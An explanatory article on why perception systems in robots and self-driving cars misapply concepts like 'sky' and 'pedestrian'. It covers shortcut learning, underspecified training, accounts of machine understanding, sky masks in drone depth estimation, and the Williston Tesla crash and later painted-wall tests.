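# How robots and self-driving cars misapply concepts such as "sky" and "pedestrian"

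## Concepts, categories and training data

A robot or self-driving car sorts what its sensors detect into categories, such as "sky", "road" or "pedestrian", and acts on the result. Most of these machines learn their categories from examples that people have labelled. A machine can label thousands of new examples correctly and still miss part of what a word like "sky" means, as two thought experiments illustrate. In one, a robot that learned "sky" from outdoor photographs enters a room with clouds painted on the ceiling and classifies the ceiling as sky. In the other, a self-driving car comes up behind a child in a toy pedal car and fails to treat the child as a pedestrian.

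A machine's concept is whatever the system uses to sort things into a category and draw conclusions about them, such as how they will move. The conclusions matter as much as the sorting. If a car's software labels a child "pedestrian" but forecasts that the child will keep to the lane as a vehicle would, it has got only the easier half right. A system has a shallow understanding of a category when it relies on surface cues that usually accompany the category, so it fails when one appears without the other. Examples of such cues are blue at the top of the picture for sky, and legs and an upright posture for a pedestrian.

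### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a small one that separates pictures of cats from all other pictures. Each picture is 28 pixels by 28, which makes 784 values, so the program can treat it as a point in a space of 784 dimensions. People label the training pictures "cat" or "not cat". The program is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with adjustable numbers, and training gradually changes those numbers until the outputs match the labels. This produces a decision boundary, a surface in the space with "cat" on one side and "not cat" on the other. In networks built from the most common kind of unit, the surface consists of many flat pieces joined at creases.

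The labelled points constrain the boundary only in the regions where they occur. Elsewhere, its position is a by-product of the network's calculations. Annotators assign the labels by following a label definition, the written rule for deciding which category an object belongs to. The network receives the labels but not the reasons for them. If the rule puts a child in a pedal car under "vehicle", a network that learns the rule perfectly will misclassify the child as a vehicle, and whoever wrote the rule will be at fault.

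The training distribution is the range and frequency of situations represented in the data a system learned from: so many sunny streets, so few snowy ones, no ballrooms. Mathematically it is a probability distribution $P$ over pairs of an input $x$ and its correct label $y$. Developers normally set aside a random share of the data as a test set and score the finished network $f$ on that. Because the test examples come from the same $P$ as the training examples, the score estimates the average error

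$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\ell(f(x),y),$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a good test score as a contract about average performance on future data from $P$. It makes no promise about any single case, or about data from anywhere else.

An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the inputs represented in the training data. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of 11 crashes between 2018 and 2021 in which Teslas on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran into stationary emergency vehicles. A fire engine parked across a fast lane is certainly rare, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs may have caused the crashes, but a weakness in the sensors or an inattentive driver could also explain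 them.

Unfamiliar input does not always cause a failure. *Out-of-distribution sky color and image segmentation* describes an informal test of Mask R-CNN, a network that outlines objects in images, on a handful of pictures with skies recoloured green, yellow, red and purple. The network still found the people and the cars. The test was tiny, and it covered only the detection of people and cars, not of the sky. A network that finds cars by their shape makes little use of sky colour. Whether an unfamiliar input causes a failure depends on whether the unfamiliar part affects the cues the network relies on.

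### From sensors to steering

A driving system may use cameras, lidar and radar. A camera records colour and brightness, and software has to work out distance from the image. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, producing a three-dimensional cloud of points without colour. Radar does much the same with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but it copes better with rain and fog, and it measures an object's speed towards or away from the car directly, from the change in the echo's frequency. These sensors fail in different ways, which is a reason to carry more than one. For example, painted clouds look like clouds in a camera image, but lidar gets an echo from the plaster and none from a clear sky. Guidehouse Insights' *Automated Driving Isn't Magic and Shouldn't Be Treated as Such* points out that all three sensors work only along a line of sight. People have the same limit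 but make up for it with object permanence, the knowledge, acquired in infancy, that a thing out of view still exists.

Many driving systems process data in three stages. Perception finds objects and classifies them, prediction forecasts how each one will move over the next few seconds, and planning chooses the car's own movement. Prediction software often makes different assumptions about each category, forecasting that a vehicle will follow its lane but allowing for a pedestrian to step off the kerb in almost any direction. A mistaken category at the perception stage can therefore lead to a wrong forecast and a poor choice of movement. Even a correct label doesn't determine what a particular pedestrian will do. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) argued that cars could forecast pedestrians' movements more accurately by inferring their beliefs, such as whether they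 think it is safe to cross.

Planning can reduce or worsen the effects of misclassifying an object. Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys* predicted that planners would treat driving as a partially observed Markov decision process. In this mathematical model, the car never knows the full state of the road, so it assigns a probability to each possible state and picks the action with the best expected result. Such a planner can brake for something that is probably a vehicle but has a one-in-ten chance of being a child. If the perception system passes on only the label "vehicle", the planner can't take that chance into account.

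Newer systems learn these stages jointly. Developers train one network, or several linked ones, to turn sensor data into a path for the car, so a bad path leads to corrections in every stage, including the processing of camera images. Such a system may never output the word "pedestrian", but it still has to treat pedestrians differently from parked cars. Whatever inside it produces that difference is its concept of a pedestrian, which is harder for an engineer to find and inspect than a label.

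### Two rules, one test score

Suppose a network has to decide whether a picture shows the sky. The developer tests it on 10,000 outdoor photographs, all taken on clear days, some showing the sky and others only lawn or pavement. The network might have learned either of two rules. The colour rule labels a picture "sky" when something at the top of it is blue. The open-air rule labels a picture "sky" when it shows open air above the ground. Both rules score 100% on these photographs. The machine is then used somewhere new, where it classifies 1,000 more pictures. Of these, 950 are outdoor views of the same kind and 50 are ceilings painted as blue sky.

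| Share correct | 10,000 test photographs | 950 new outdoor views | 50 painted ceilings | All 1,000 new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour rule | 100% | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Open-air rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The colour rule gets 5% of the new pictures wrong, including every ceiling. If the thousand pictures included five ceilings instead of fifty, the overall error would fall to 0.5%, but the rule would still get every ceiling wrong. One remedy is to score each subgroup separately, which D'Amour and colleagues call a stratified evaluation. This helps only if somebody has thought of painted ceilings as a subgroup and photographed some.

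The general argument takes a few lines. Write $f$ for the colour rule and $g$ for the open-air rule, and let $D$ be the set of inputs on which they disagree. If each wrong answer counts as one error, the error rates of the two rules can differ by at most the probability of landing in $D$:

$$|R_P(f) - R_P(g)| \le P(D).$$

In the example, $P(D) = 0$, so both rules will get the same score on every test set drawn from $P$, however large. Under the deployment distribution $Q$, the distribution of inputs the machine receives in use, $Q(D) = 0.05$. Since $g$ is right about the ceilings, $f$ is wrong on that entire 5% of inputs. The difference can stay hidden even if $P(D)$ is above zero. If one photograph in 100,000 showed a painted ceiling, the chance that a random test set of 10,000 contained none would be $(1 - 0.00001)^{10000}$, or about 90%.

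The colour rule relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right label in the training data but is not what makes the label right. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) defines a shortcut solution by its error, which is low under the training distribution but far higher than a better solution's under some other distribution. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all predicted the category. The network learned to use location, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing when the researchers removed the link between location and category.

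The data could not determine whether the network would rely on location, so its design and training method did. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have taken this shortcut. They also point to the usual training objective, which encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and to the usual training methods, which favour simple functions. Blue pixels near the upper edge of an image are much simpler to detect than open air. More data of the same kind does little to help, because large datasets contain systematic biases too. People can make this kind of mistake as well. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) describes a child who gets cotton candy at the zoo and from then on predicts cotton candy on every visit.

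When many rules score equally well on a test, chance partly determines which one training produces. D'Amour and colleagues call such a training process underspecified. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, differing only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. All 50 scored close to 75.9% on the usual test, with a spread of about 0.11 points. Yet across the image, language and medical systems they studied, models that scored about equally on the ordinary test behaved differently on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness. They also built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data on a mostly British population, all about equally accurate on British test subjects. Accuracy on those subjects had a rank correlation of only 0.135 with accuracy on people outside that group, so it was almost no help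 in identifying which predictors would work best for other people.

They contrast this with cases in which the shortcut improves the test score. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had put around lesions they judged cancerous. A network that ignored the ink would have scored worse on that data, because the ink helped predict the diagnosis. The sky example is more awkward in one respect, because the good rule scores only as well as the shortcut, so the test gives no reason to choose it.

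A label can have more than two possible readings. Achille and Soatto (2022), in *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, imagine a set of pictures that an annotator has labelled "kitchen". The set contains only the pictures and that word, and the same pictures would also fit "indoors", "furniture" or "white stuff". To make the annotator's concept clear, the set would need to include outdoor kitchens, kitchens in unusual shapes and materials, and views in different light and from different angles.

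By contrast, a child who correctly points out the sky in twenty pictures almost certainly understands the concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that people misunderstand concepts in structured ways, so examiners can choose a few questions that nobody with a known misunderstanding would get right. A machine that misunderstands a concept in ways no person would can pass the same exam. Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, saw this in two systems that solved visual puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests. The better one got 89% of the standard test puzzles right, but on new puzzles that used the same ideas in other forms, it got 62% for "sameness" and 68% for "progression". The other got 73% on the standard puzzles, then 49% for "sameness" and 44% for "progression" on the new ones. The researchers had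 designed the new puzzles to be easy for people, though they had not yet tested them on any. Both systems are now old, and their scores don't show what current models can do, but the method of varying everything about a concept's presentation and checking whether the answers stay correct is still useful.

### What counts as understanding

Whether a machine with the colour rule understands "sky" badly or not at all depends on what understanding is. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) sorts accounts of understanding into two main families. On a model-based account, a system understands something because of what it has inside, such as representations that match the thing's structure. On an ability-based account, it understands because of what it can do.

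Their example compares two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of observed distances and gets 83% of the test questions right. EQUATION computes $d = \frac{1}{2}gt^2$, which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. Someone who equates understanding with test scores will say LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Someone with a model-based account will prefer EQUATION because it contains the relation between time and distance, while the table holds only some of that relation's results.

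An ability-based account can reach the same verdict if the test changes. Suppose the table has entries only for whole seconds, and the question is about 2.5 seconds. EQUATION gives about 31 metres and LOOK-UP has no entry. Chen and colleagues take neither side and identify a difficulty for each. An internal model that has no effect on behaviour hardly amounts to understanding, just as a student who often misapplies Newton's law hardly understands it. The difficulty for the ability-based account is that no finite number of successes settles how broad the ability is. They cite a system trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, although the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. That may not matter for trips between familiar addresses, but it would matter if a road were closed.

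Some philosophers add a requirement about a system's history. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". On this view, the class is about strawberries because the training pictures showed strawberries and the annotators meant strawberries. This matters to road users because it ties a car's "pedestrian" category to what the annotators counted as a pedestrian. Subjective experience is another possible requirement, but it has little bearing on whether a car brakes.

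The two main accounts of understanding define its depth differently. In the model-based view, understanding is deeper when the model contains more basic principles. In the ability-based view, it is deeper when it supports success in a wider range of situations, including situations unlike the training data. The colour rule is shallow by both definitions. In practice, the ability-based view is easier to apply to a car, because an investigator can observe what the car did, while the contents of a large network are still hard to read.

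Even strong current models can name a thing correctly without knowing what to do about it. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI models for robots recognise and respond to risks, includes tasks in which the robot should carry on under certain constraints. In some cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 identified the risk and chose the right type of response, but it still handled 20.2% of those cases wrongly. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the figure was 58.8%. An item from *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, illustrates this kind of gap. It shows a wheeled robot lying upside down, and the model has to say what the robot would need in order to move. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, answered that the robot needed power and a program to turn its wheels, although the wheels were in the air. One example chosen as an illustration can't show how often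 such failures happen, but this one is hard to attribute to ignorance of what wheels are for.

Freeborn's account draws on both families. A system systematically understands a property of something when it contains an adequate model that tracks real regularities, when stable links connect the model to the thing itself, and when the system can derive reliable predictions from the model. Understanding of this kind comes in degrees, with pure memorisation at the bottom of the scale. To tell the two apart, Freeborn proposes changing features that have no bearing on the property and checking that the answer stays the same. In symbols, if $\hat{p}(S,\omega)$ is what system $S$ predicts in situation $\omega$, and $\pi$ is any change of the irrelevant kind, then

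$$\hat{p}(S,\omega) \approx \hat{p}(S,\pi(\omega)).$$

A rule that identifies the sky by its colour fails at sunset, when the sky turns orange. Freeborn offers stability, meaning that a classification stays the same when irrelevant features change, only as a necessary condition. A ceiling painted to look like the sky shows why stability could not be sufficient, since the classification should change when the sky is replaced by a ceiling that looks the same. A full test of a concept therefore needs to vary both relevant and irrelevant features, and someone has to decide beforehand which features are irrelevant. Freeborn concedes that this choice depends on the tester's interests.

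Sensors and the software that prepares their data are part of what links a model to the world, so Freeborn often credits understanding to the whole deployed system rather than to the network alone. Adding a lidar could therefore improve a robot's grasp of "sky" even if its image classifier stayed the same.

Freeborn's main conclusion is the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, which holds that deep learning systems often do understand, but in fragments. Each fragment is reliable in its own region, but the fragments do not combine into a few principles that apply everywhere. The systems' internal variables also tend to match poorly with the natural variables of the thing they model. A car might then have one reliable way of recognising adults on pavements and another for cyclists, but no single concept of a person that covers both and applies whatever the person is sitting in. This example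 extrapolates from Freeborn's work, which uses tidier cases from geometry, algebra and games, but it fits the observation that the same system can be excellent on most streets and baffling on one.

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) hesitates to grant networks concepts, even on a modest account that allows animals to have them. On that account, concepts must combine freely. A dog that treats the same neighbour as a hunting partner on one occasion and as a threat on another has separate concepts of the neighbour and of the two roles. The psychologist Irene Pepperberg's parrot Alex could respond correctly when she asked whether two unfamiliar objects were the same in colour or in shape. Boge argues that networks have functional concept proxies, which are internal structures that provide the abilities concepts give to people, until they fail in ways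 that show them to be stand-ins. Recognising the child in the pedal car requires this sort of combining, because the system must combine "person" with "sitting in something on wheels" and still classify the child as a person.

Boge is equally wary of the opposite mistake, which is to assume that a rule is shallow because it is alien to us. Researchers speak of a Clever Hans problem when a network succeeds through cues that do not carry over to new data. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. There could also be an "Actually Smart Hans", a network that succeeds through features that carry over very well but for which humans have no concept. For example, some unnamed regularity in the way light falls might separate skies from ceilings in every building.

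An outside observer cannot tell such a rule from a shortcut until an input makes them produce different outputs. Achille and Soatto formalize this difficulty by defining understanding as the point at which a learner, after finitely many examples, settles on a description that covers every possible instance of a concept. A learner can reach that point for some concepts, but an outside observer cannot in general confirm this in finite time. Achille and Soatto therefore conclude that checking must continue for as long as the system is in use.

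## A painted ceiling taken for the sky

Imagine a drone with one camera and no lidar filming a hotel ballroom whose ceiling is painted blue with white clouds. Its developers trained the vision software on outdoor photographs, and its flight software treats sky as open space. The operator tells the drone to climb for a wider view. If the vision software labels the ceiling "sky", nothing from the camera will make the flight software stop the climb.

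A person in the ballroom would not make this mistake for long, however good the painting. People know that the sky is outdoors, that it has no surface and that nobody can reach it, and they remember coming in through a door. They expect the sky to change with the weather and the hour, so they would conclude that the clouds are painted if they have not moved in ten minutes. If they climbed two metres, a painted cloud five metres up would look much bigger, while a real one would look the same.

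A robot can learn very little of this from a labelled photograph, which contains colours, textures, positions in the frame and an annotator's decision about which parts are sky. In *Towards a Framework for Visual Intelligence in Service Robotics*, Chiatti, Motta and Daga (2020) list the kinds of knowledge that a robot's vision needs beyond appearance, including everyday physics and cause and effect. Their example is a robot that inspects a laboratory for hazards. To recognise the danger of a portable heater on a pile of paper, it has to know that heaters get hot and that paper burns, even if its data include no such fire, just as the drone would need to know that rooms have ceilings.

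### How software finds the sky

Sky segmentation decides whether each pixel in an image shows sky, producing a sky mask. *Sky Optimization*, by Liba, Cai and colleagues, describes a system that Google researchers built to improve the look of night skies in phone photographs. Human annotators drew polygons on each training picture to divide it into "sky", "not sky" and "undetermined". Clouds, the moon and stars counted as sky. The undetermined areas included the edges of trees, where marking every pixel by hand would have taken too long. For each pixel in these areas, a program estimated the probability that it was sky by comparing its colour with the colours of the annotated sky in the same picture, and relabelled it "sky" if the probability was above 0.6. Colour therefore decided some of the labels that networks later learned from.

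The researchers then trained a U-Net on about 120,000 images. A U-Net is a network that condenses an image to capture its overall layout, then expands it again to label individual pixels. This one estimates the likelihood, from 0 to 1, that each pixel is sky.

Other projects borrow a sky category from a general dataset. In Cityscapes, a widely used collection of labelled street scenes, sky is category 10. *Seg-Wild* (2025), a method for building three-dimensional models from collections of photographs, used a network trained on Cityscapes and treated as sky any pixel that the network assigned to category 10 with a confidence of at least 0.5. Small errors did little harm because the project used the resulting masks only as a rough guide. But a network trained on street scenes has had little chance to learn that a blue surface overhead can be a painted ceiling.

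Some methods include an explicit rule about where the sky can be. *Layered Interpretation of Street View Images* (2015) divided street scenes into ground, vehicles, pedestrians, buildings and sky, and constrained the order in which these could appear in each column of the image. In the thesis *Data Scientific Approach to Solve Occlusion in AR* (2023), Saxena wanted to show planners how a virtual wind turbine would look in a real landscape. One of the thesis's methods finds the sky by grouping pixels by colour and position, and the thesis assumes that the picture shows an outdoor landscape. That assumption is sensible for wind turbines but false in a ballroom, where the highest thing in the frame is usually the ceiling.

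The closest documented case to the painted ceiling comes from Google's phone project. Liba and colleagues found that a model trained mostly on pictures containing sky sometimes labelled other uniform surfaces as sky, such as indoor walls. The first step of the thought experiment has therefore happened, even without paint that imitated the sky. The researchers searched for more pictures like the ones the model had got wrong, labelled them entirely "not sky", and added them to the training set. This is an easy remedy once somebody has noticed the mistake. It might not work for the ballroom ceiling, because the added pictures showed uniform surfaces and painted clouds have the texture of a real sky as well as the colour.

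### From a wrong label to a missing obstacle

A wrong sky mask on a phone spoils a photograph, but on a drone it could remove an obstacle from the data that the flight software uses. This could happen in two ways.

The more direct one applies to drones that use the sky mask itself to avoid collisions. *Sky-GVINS* (2023), a paper on navigation among tall buildings, cites an earlier system that separated sky from everything else to detect obstacles for small autonomous aircraft, and *Sky Segmentation Approach to obstacle avoidance* (2011) belongs to the same line of work. This approach treats anything sticking up into the sky as a possible obstacle and the sky itself as clear. If such a system labelled a ceiling "sky", it would treat the ceiling as clear too. Indoors, engineers have had good reason to use other cues. Kuijpers, De Wagter and de Croon (2016), in *The influence of a bottom camera*,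 extended a method in which a small indoor drone detects obstacles by recognising the floor, so a painted ceiling should affect it much less.

The other way is through depth estimation, in which a network predicts how far away each part of an image is. Many such networks work with disparity, the shift in an object's position between the images from two cameras side by side. If the cameras are a distance $b$ apart and have focal length $f$, an object at distance $d$ has disparity

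$$z = \frac{bf}{d}.$$

The farther away the object, the smaller the disparity, and for something infinitely far away it is zero.

Developers often train these networks on distances measured by lidar, which gets no echo from the sky. *PureCLIP-Depth* (2026) notes that the sky's depth is infinite in theory, but that lidar often gives the network no correct value to learn there. In a driving dataset of 174,437 images, *USAM-Net* (2025) found no valid measurements in the top quarter of the picture. Networks trained on such data still produce a depth for the sky, and nothing in training penalises a wrong one. *Live Reconstruction of Large-Scale Dynamic Outdoor Worlds* (2019) discarded every predicted depth outside the area the lidar had covered.

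A common alternative is to fill the gap with a sky mask. *Depth Anything* (2024), a depth model trained on 1.5 million labelled and 62 million unlabelled images, used a separate segmentation model to find the sky and set its disparity to zero. *USegScene* (2022) put the same idea into the training objective, as a penalty of the form

$$L_{\text{sky}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p\,:\,S(p)=\text{sky}} |M(p)|,$$

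where $S(p)$ is the category that the segmentation network gives to pixel $p$, $M(p)$ is the predicted disparity there, and $N$ is the number of sky pixels. The penalty disappears only when every pixel labelled "sky" is infinitely far away. If $S$ gave the label to a ceiling, training would push the ceiling towards infinity as well.

Sky masks can also delete measurements. *MegaDepth* (2018) built a training set by reconstructing scenes from internet photographs, and it removed any reconstructed depth inside the predicted sky because depths there tended to be wrong. Where the mask wrongly covered part of a building, this would have deleted a real measurement. Masks can also reduce accuracy for other reasons. When *USAM-Net* assigned zero disparity to an automatically generated sky mask, the depth maps looked better but accuracy on the test data fell significantly.

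Whether a wrong sky mask would make a drone hit the ceiling depends on how the drone's software represents the sky. *Introducing a Class-Aware Metric for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) reports that the sky is commonly given either the greatest possible distance or a distance of zero. These conventions have opposite effects on a drone, as a hypothetical change to the flight controller in *GoalSwarm* (2026), a system for teams of drones that search for objects, can illustrate. The controller divides the depth image into five sectors and registers an obstacle when the mean distance in a sector is below 1.0 metre. Its rule uses no sky mask, but the hypothetical version adds one and sets the maximum distance at 10 metres. In this example, a vaulted ceiling curves down to the drone's height and fills the central sector, 0.8 metres away, and the mask wrongly covers half of it.

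| Treatment of the pixels labelled "sky" | Mean distance in the sector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the true distance | 0.8 m | Obstacle |
| Set to the maximum, 10 m | 5.4 m | Clear |
| Set to zero | 0.4 m | Obstacle |
| Delete, and average the rest | 0.8 m | Obstacle |

Under the maximum-distance convention, a much smaller error would be enough. If the mask covers a share $q$ of the sector, the controller misses the ceiling when

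$$0.8(1-q) + 10q \ge 1.0,$$

which is true once $q$ reaches about 2.2%, or one pixel in 46. A controller that used the nearest distance in the sector instead of the mean would miss the ceiling only if the mask covered all of the parts within a metre. With the zero-distance convention, the drone would turn away from the ceiling, but it might also refuse to fly under a real sky.

There is some evidence for each step in this sequence. Liba and colleagues observed indoor walls labelled as sky, Depth Anything and USegScene treat pixels masked as sky as infinitely far away, and GoalSwarm steers by average depth. That these steps would combine to cause a collision with a painted ceiling is an inference, and the sequence could easily be interrupted. The depth models apply their masks during training, and a trained model estimates distance from the whole image. Depth Anything's training images included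 indoor scenes, so it might well place a painted ceiling at the right distance. A simple range sensor pointing upwards would also detect the ceiling. Some recent work relies less on the sky label and tests for solid matter. *SkyShield* (2026), for example, is a benchmark in which software for low-flying drones has to work out which parts of the space ahead are occupied.

### Tests with strange skies

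The recoloured-sky test described earlier, Stanislav Fort's *Out-of-distribution sky color and image segmentation*, is evidence against the broader worry that an oddly coloured sky disrupts recognition of everything else in a picture. The harder of Fort's two pictures was a poster for the film *The Martian*, in which orange sky surrounds an astronaut. Fort cut out the astronaut and changed the background to green, purple, blue and yellow. Mask R-CNN found the astronaut every time, with 99% confidence against both green and blue. It also made a few false detections. Against green, it labelled part of the astronaut and his bag a "horse", with 47% confidence, and against yellow it labelled his helmet-mounted camera a "bottle". It also detected the horse against ordinary blue, with 22% confidence, so Fort suspected that the astronaut's brownish colour was more responsible than the background.

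The ballroom has a ceiling painted the colour of the sky, whereas Fort's pictures showed a sky in the wrong colour. The test also did not cover recognition of the sky itself.

*Geometric Deep Learning For Camera Pose Prediction* (2025), a doctoral thesis, did test sky recognition itself, using the skyline to work out how far a camera is tilted. A simple edge-finding method drew the line in the wrong place when brightness from the sky fell on the grass. A network trained on a public set of sky pictures, and then on a hundred pictures collected for the project, succeeded more than 90% of the time on average but failed in extreme cases such as overexposure. The thesis advises against using the method where water on the ground reflects the scene, because the sky and the ground then have similar colours. A flooded field that reflects clouds is much like the painted ceiling, since both look like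 sky but are not.

Networks can also fail to recognise a real sky. *Modeling Depth Ambiguity* (2026) introduces a depth model with its own component for sky and tests it on three sequences from Sintel, an animated film. The score is intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true skies divided by the total area covered by either, so a perfect mask scores 1. On one sequence, where sky filled most of the frame, the score was close to zero. The model's synthetic training images included no such scenes. The researchers compared their model with the separate sky network supplied with Depth Anything 3, a recent depth model. They presumed that this network had learned from a much wider range of pictures, and they expect better training coverage to close the gap. Until then, a drone that uses their model and points its camera straight up at the ballroom ceiling might correctly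 not label it "sky", but only because it would also fail to label a real sky.

Whether it is worse to miss real sky or to label something else as sky depends on the use. Saxena measures sky masks by precision, the share of pixels labelled "sky" that really are sky, and recall, the share of real sky that gets the label. For photographs, Liba and colleagues made the final stage of their system favour "sky" in doubtful cases, to avoid leaving patches of sky unprocessed. Even a mask that works well for photographs would then have the wrong bias for a drone that treats sky as open space. The drone needs the opposite bias, because any pixel wrongly labelled "sky" may be something solid.

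### The Williston crash

The best-known road accident blamed on confusion with the sky happened near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot was travelling east at 74 miles per hour when a lorry coming the other way turned left across the highway. The car hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath, which sheared off its roof and killed its driver. Neither the driver nor the car had braked.

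About eight weeks later, Tesla published a blog post about the crash. The post, quoted in Shelley's *Death in Tesla using autopilot function* (2016), said that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against ...". Others repeated the claim in stronger terms. DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) reported that the camera "failed to distinguish" the trailer from the sky, and Vice's *Cities Will Have to Be Redesigned to Confuse Invading Robots* reported that the car "apparently mistook the side of the truck for the sky". Tesla's wording is compatible with many causes and applies to the driver as well as to Autopilot. DW's wording implies that the image had too little contrast. Vice's is literally true only if the software had something like a category for sky and put the trailer in it.

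The evidence does not support that last claim. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), found no record that the car had detected the lorry, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. A missing detection does not show how the software interpreted the pixels. Investigators recovered images from the car's memory card, but these came from an earlier, unrelated event. The weather was clear, the sun was high and behind the car, and a driver behind the lorry said that glare was not a problem. The camera probably wasn't dazzled, although a sunlit white trailer can still be hard to pick out against a pale sky.

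There is better evidence about what the system was built to do. The NTSB concluded that it "was not designed to, and did not," identify the crossing lorry. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, explained why in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017). The chip that processed the camera images classified vehicles using a large dataset of pictures of their rear ends, in which the side of a trailer would not count as a true target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. If the camera found an object but could not classify it as a vehicle, the software could brake for it only if the radar detected it too.

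NHTSA also tested a Tesla and a Mercedes C300 on a track with an artificial target vehicle. Both avoided most of the rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively when the target crossed its path. The agency asked a dozen manufacturers about their automatic braking systems, and none said that its products up to the 2016 model year were designed to brake for crossing traffic. The Mercedes's failure suggests that the lorry's crossing path was enough to make these systems fail, whatever the colour of its trailer.

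Tesla soon gave a fuller explanation in a statement carried by Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot's automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye's system*. It attributed the failure to brake to the trailer's high, white side combined with a radar signature much like that of an overhead road sign. Good Morning America reported a similar comment from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, who said that the radar tuned out overhead signs to avoid false braking. On this account, if the car's software mistook the trailer for anything, it was a sign. Part of the cause was a deliberate compromise, because a car that brakes hard for every sign and bridge endangers the traffic behind it. The NTSB found no recorded detection of the trailer, which fits Tesla's account if the software filtered out the radar echo before logging it, but the published evidence does not establish that it did.

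The Williston crash is therefore better evidence of a narrow concept of "vehicle" than of a shallow concept of "sky". The system had learned to recognize vehicles mainly from behind, but this one was side-on. The system's makers knew of this limit. Mobileye, which supplied the camera chip, told Electrek that current systems were meant to prevent rear-end collisions and that, from 2018, its own would detect vehicles turning across a car's path. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads with an attentive driver, but the software let drivers use it on roads with crossing traffic, such as this one.

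The lorry driver and the Tesla driver also had time to prevent the crash. The NTSB calculated that they could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. In 37 minutes of driving on Autopilot, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. The board concluded that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed to the crash by permitting long periods of inattention.

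A similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019 weakens the sky explanation further. A Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove at 69 miles per hour into the side of a trailer crossing the highway, killing the car's driver. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) puts the time at 6:17 a.m., 27 minutes before sunrise, so there was no brightly lit sky for the trailer to blend into. Tesla told investigators that the vision system had not consistently detected and tracked the lorry, and that its camera detections had never matched the radar data. The Model 3 was a newer car than the one at Williston, so the crash cannot settle what happened there, but it shows that a Tesla on Autopilot could fail to brake for a crossing trailer without a bright sky behind it.

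## Painted walls and posters taken for the things they show

A picture of a thing looks like it but lacks its depth, movement and function. A mural of a road has the grey surface and converging edges of a road, but a car that tries to follow it will hit a wall. Painters suggest distance with the same cues people use to judge it in real scenes. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (2025) lists linear perspective, shading, relative size and occlusion, in which nearer things hide parts of farther ones. Software that judges distance only from these cues can't reliably tell a good mural from a street, because both contain them.

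A camera-based driving system has to interpret pictures as scenes, which becomes difficult when the scene itself contains a picture. In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) discuss an image of several cars at different distances, each taking up the same area. Someone asked which car is the largest could correctly answer that they are equal, meaning the shapes in the image, or that the farthest is the largest, meaning the cars on the street. A car's software needs to interpret its own camera image as showing real objects, but treat any mural or poster in that image as shapes on a surface.

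### A wall painted as a road

In March 2025 Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, drove a Tesla Model Y at a wall painted to look like the road ahead, a trick from the Road Runner cartoons. The Tesla, which relied on cameras, hit the wall at 40 miles per hour, according to 98.7 The River's *Self-Driving Tesla Crashes Into Wall Painted to Look Like a Road* (2025). A Lexus with a lidar-based system from Luminar stopped in time. The OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the Tesla also failed to detect obstacles in fog and heavy rain.

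The main objection to Mark Rober's wall test, CBT News reported, was that he had used Autopilot rather than Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system. Tesla North's *Tesla's FSD 13 Faces Mark Rober Wall Test* (2025) called the experiment misleading. The Tesla and the Lexus also differed in software as well as sensors. The test shows that a system with lidar could stop for the wall, but it doesn't rule out that a system with cameras could too.

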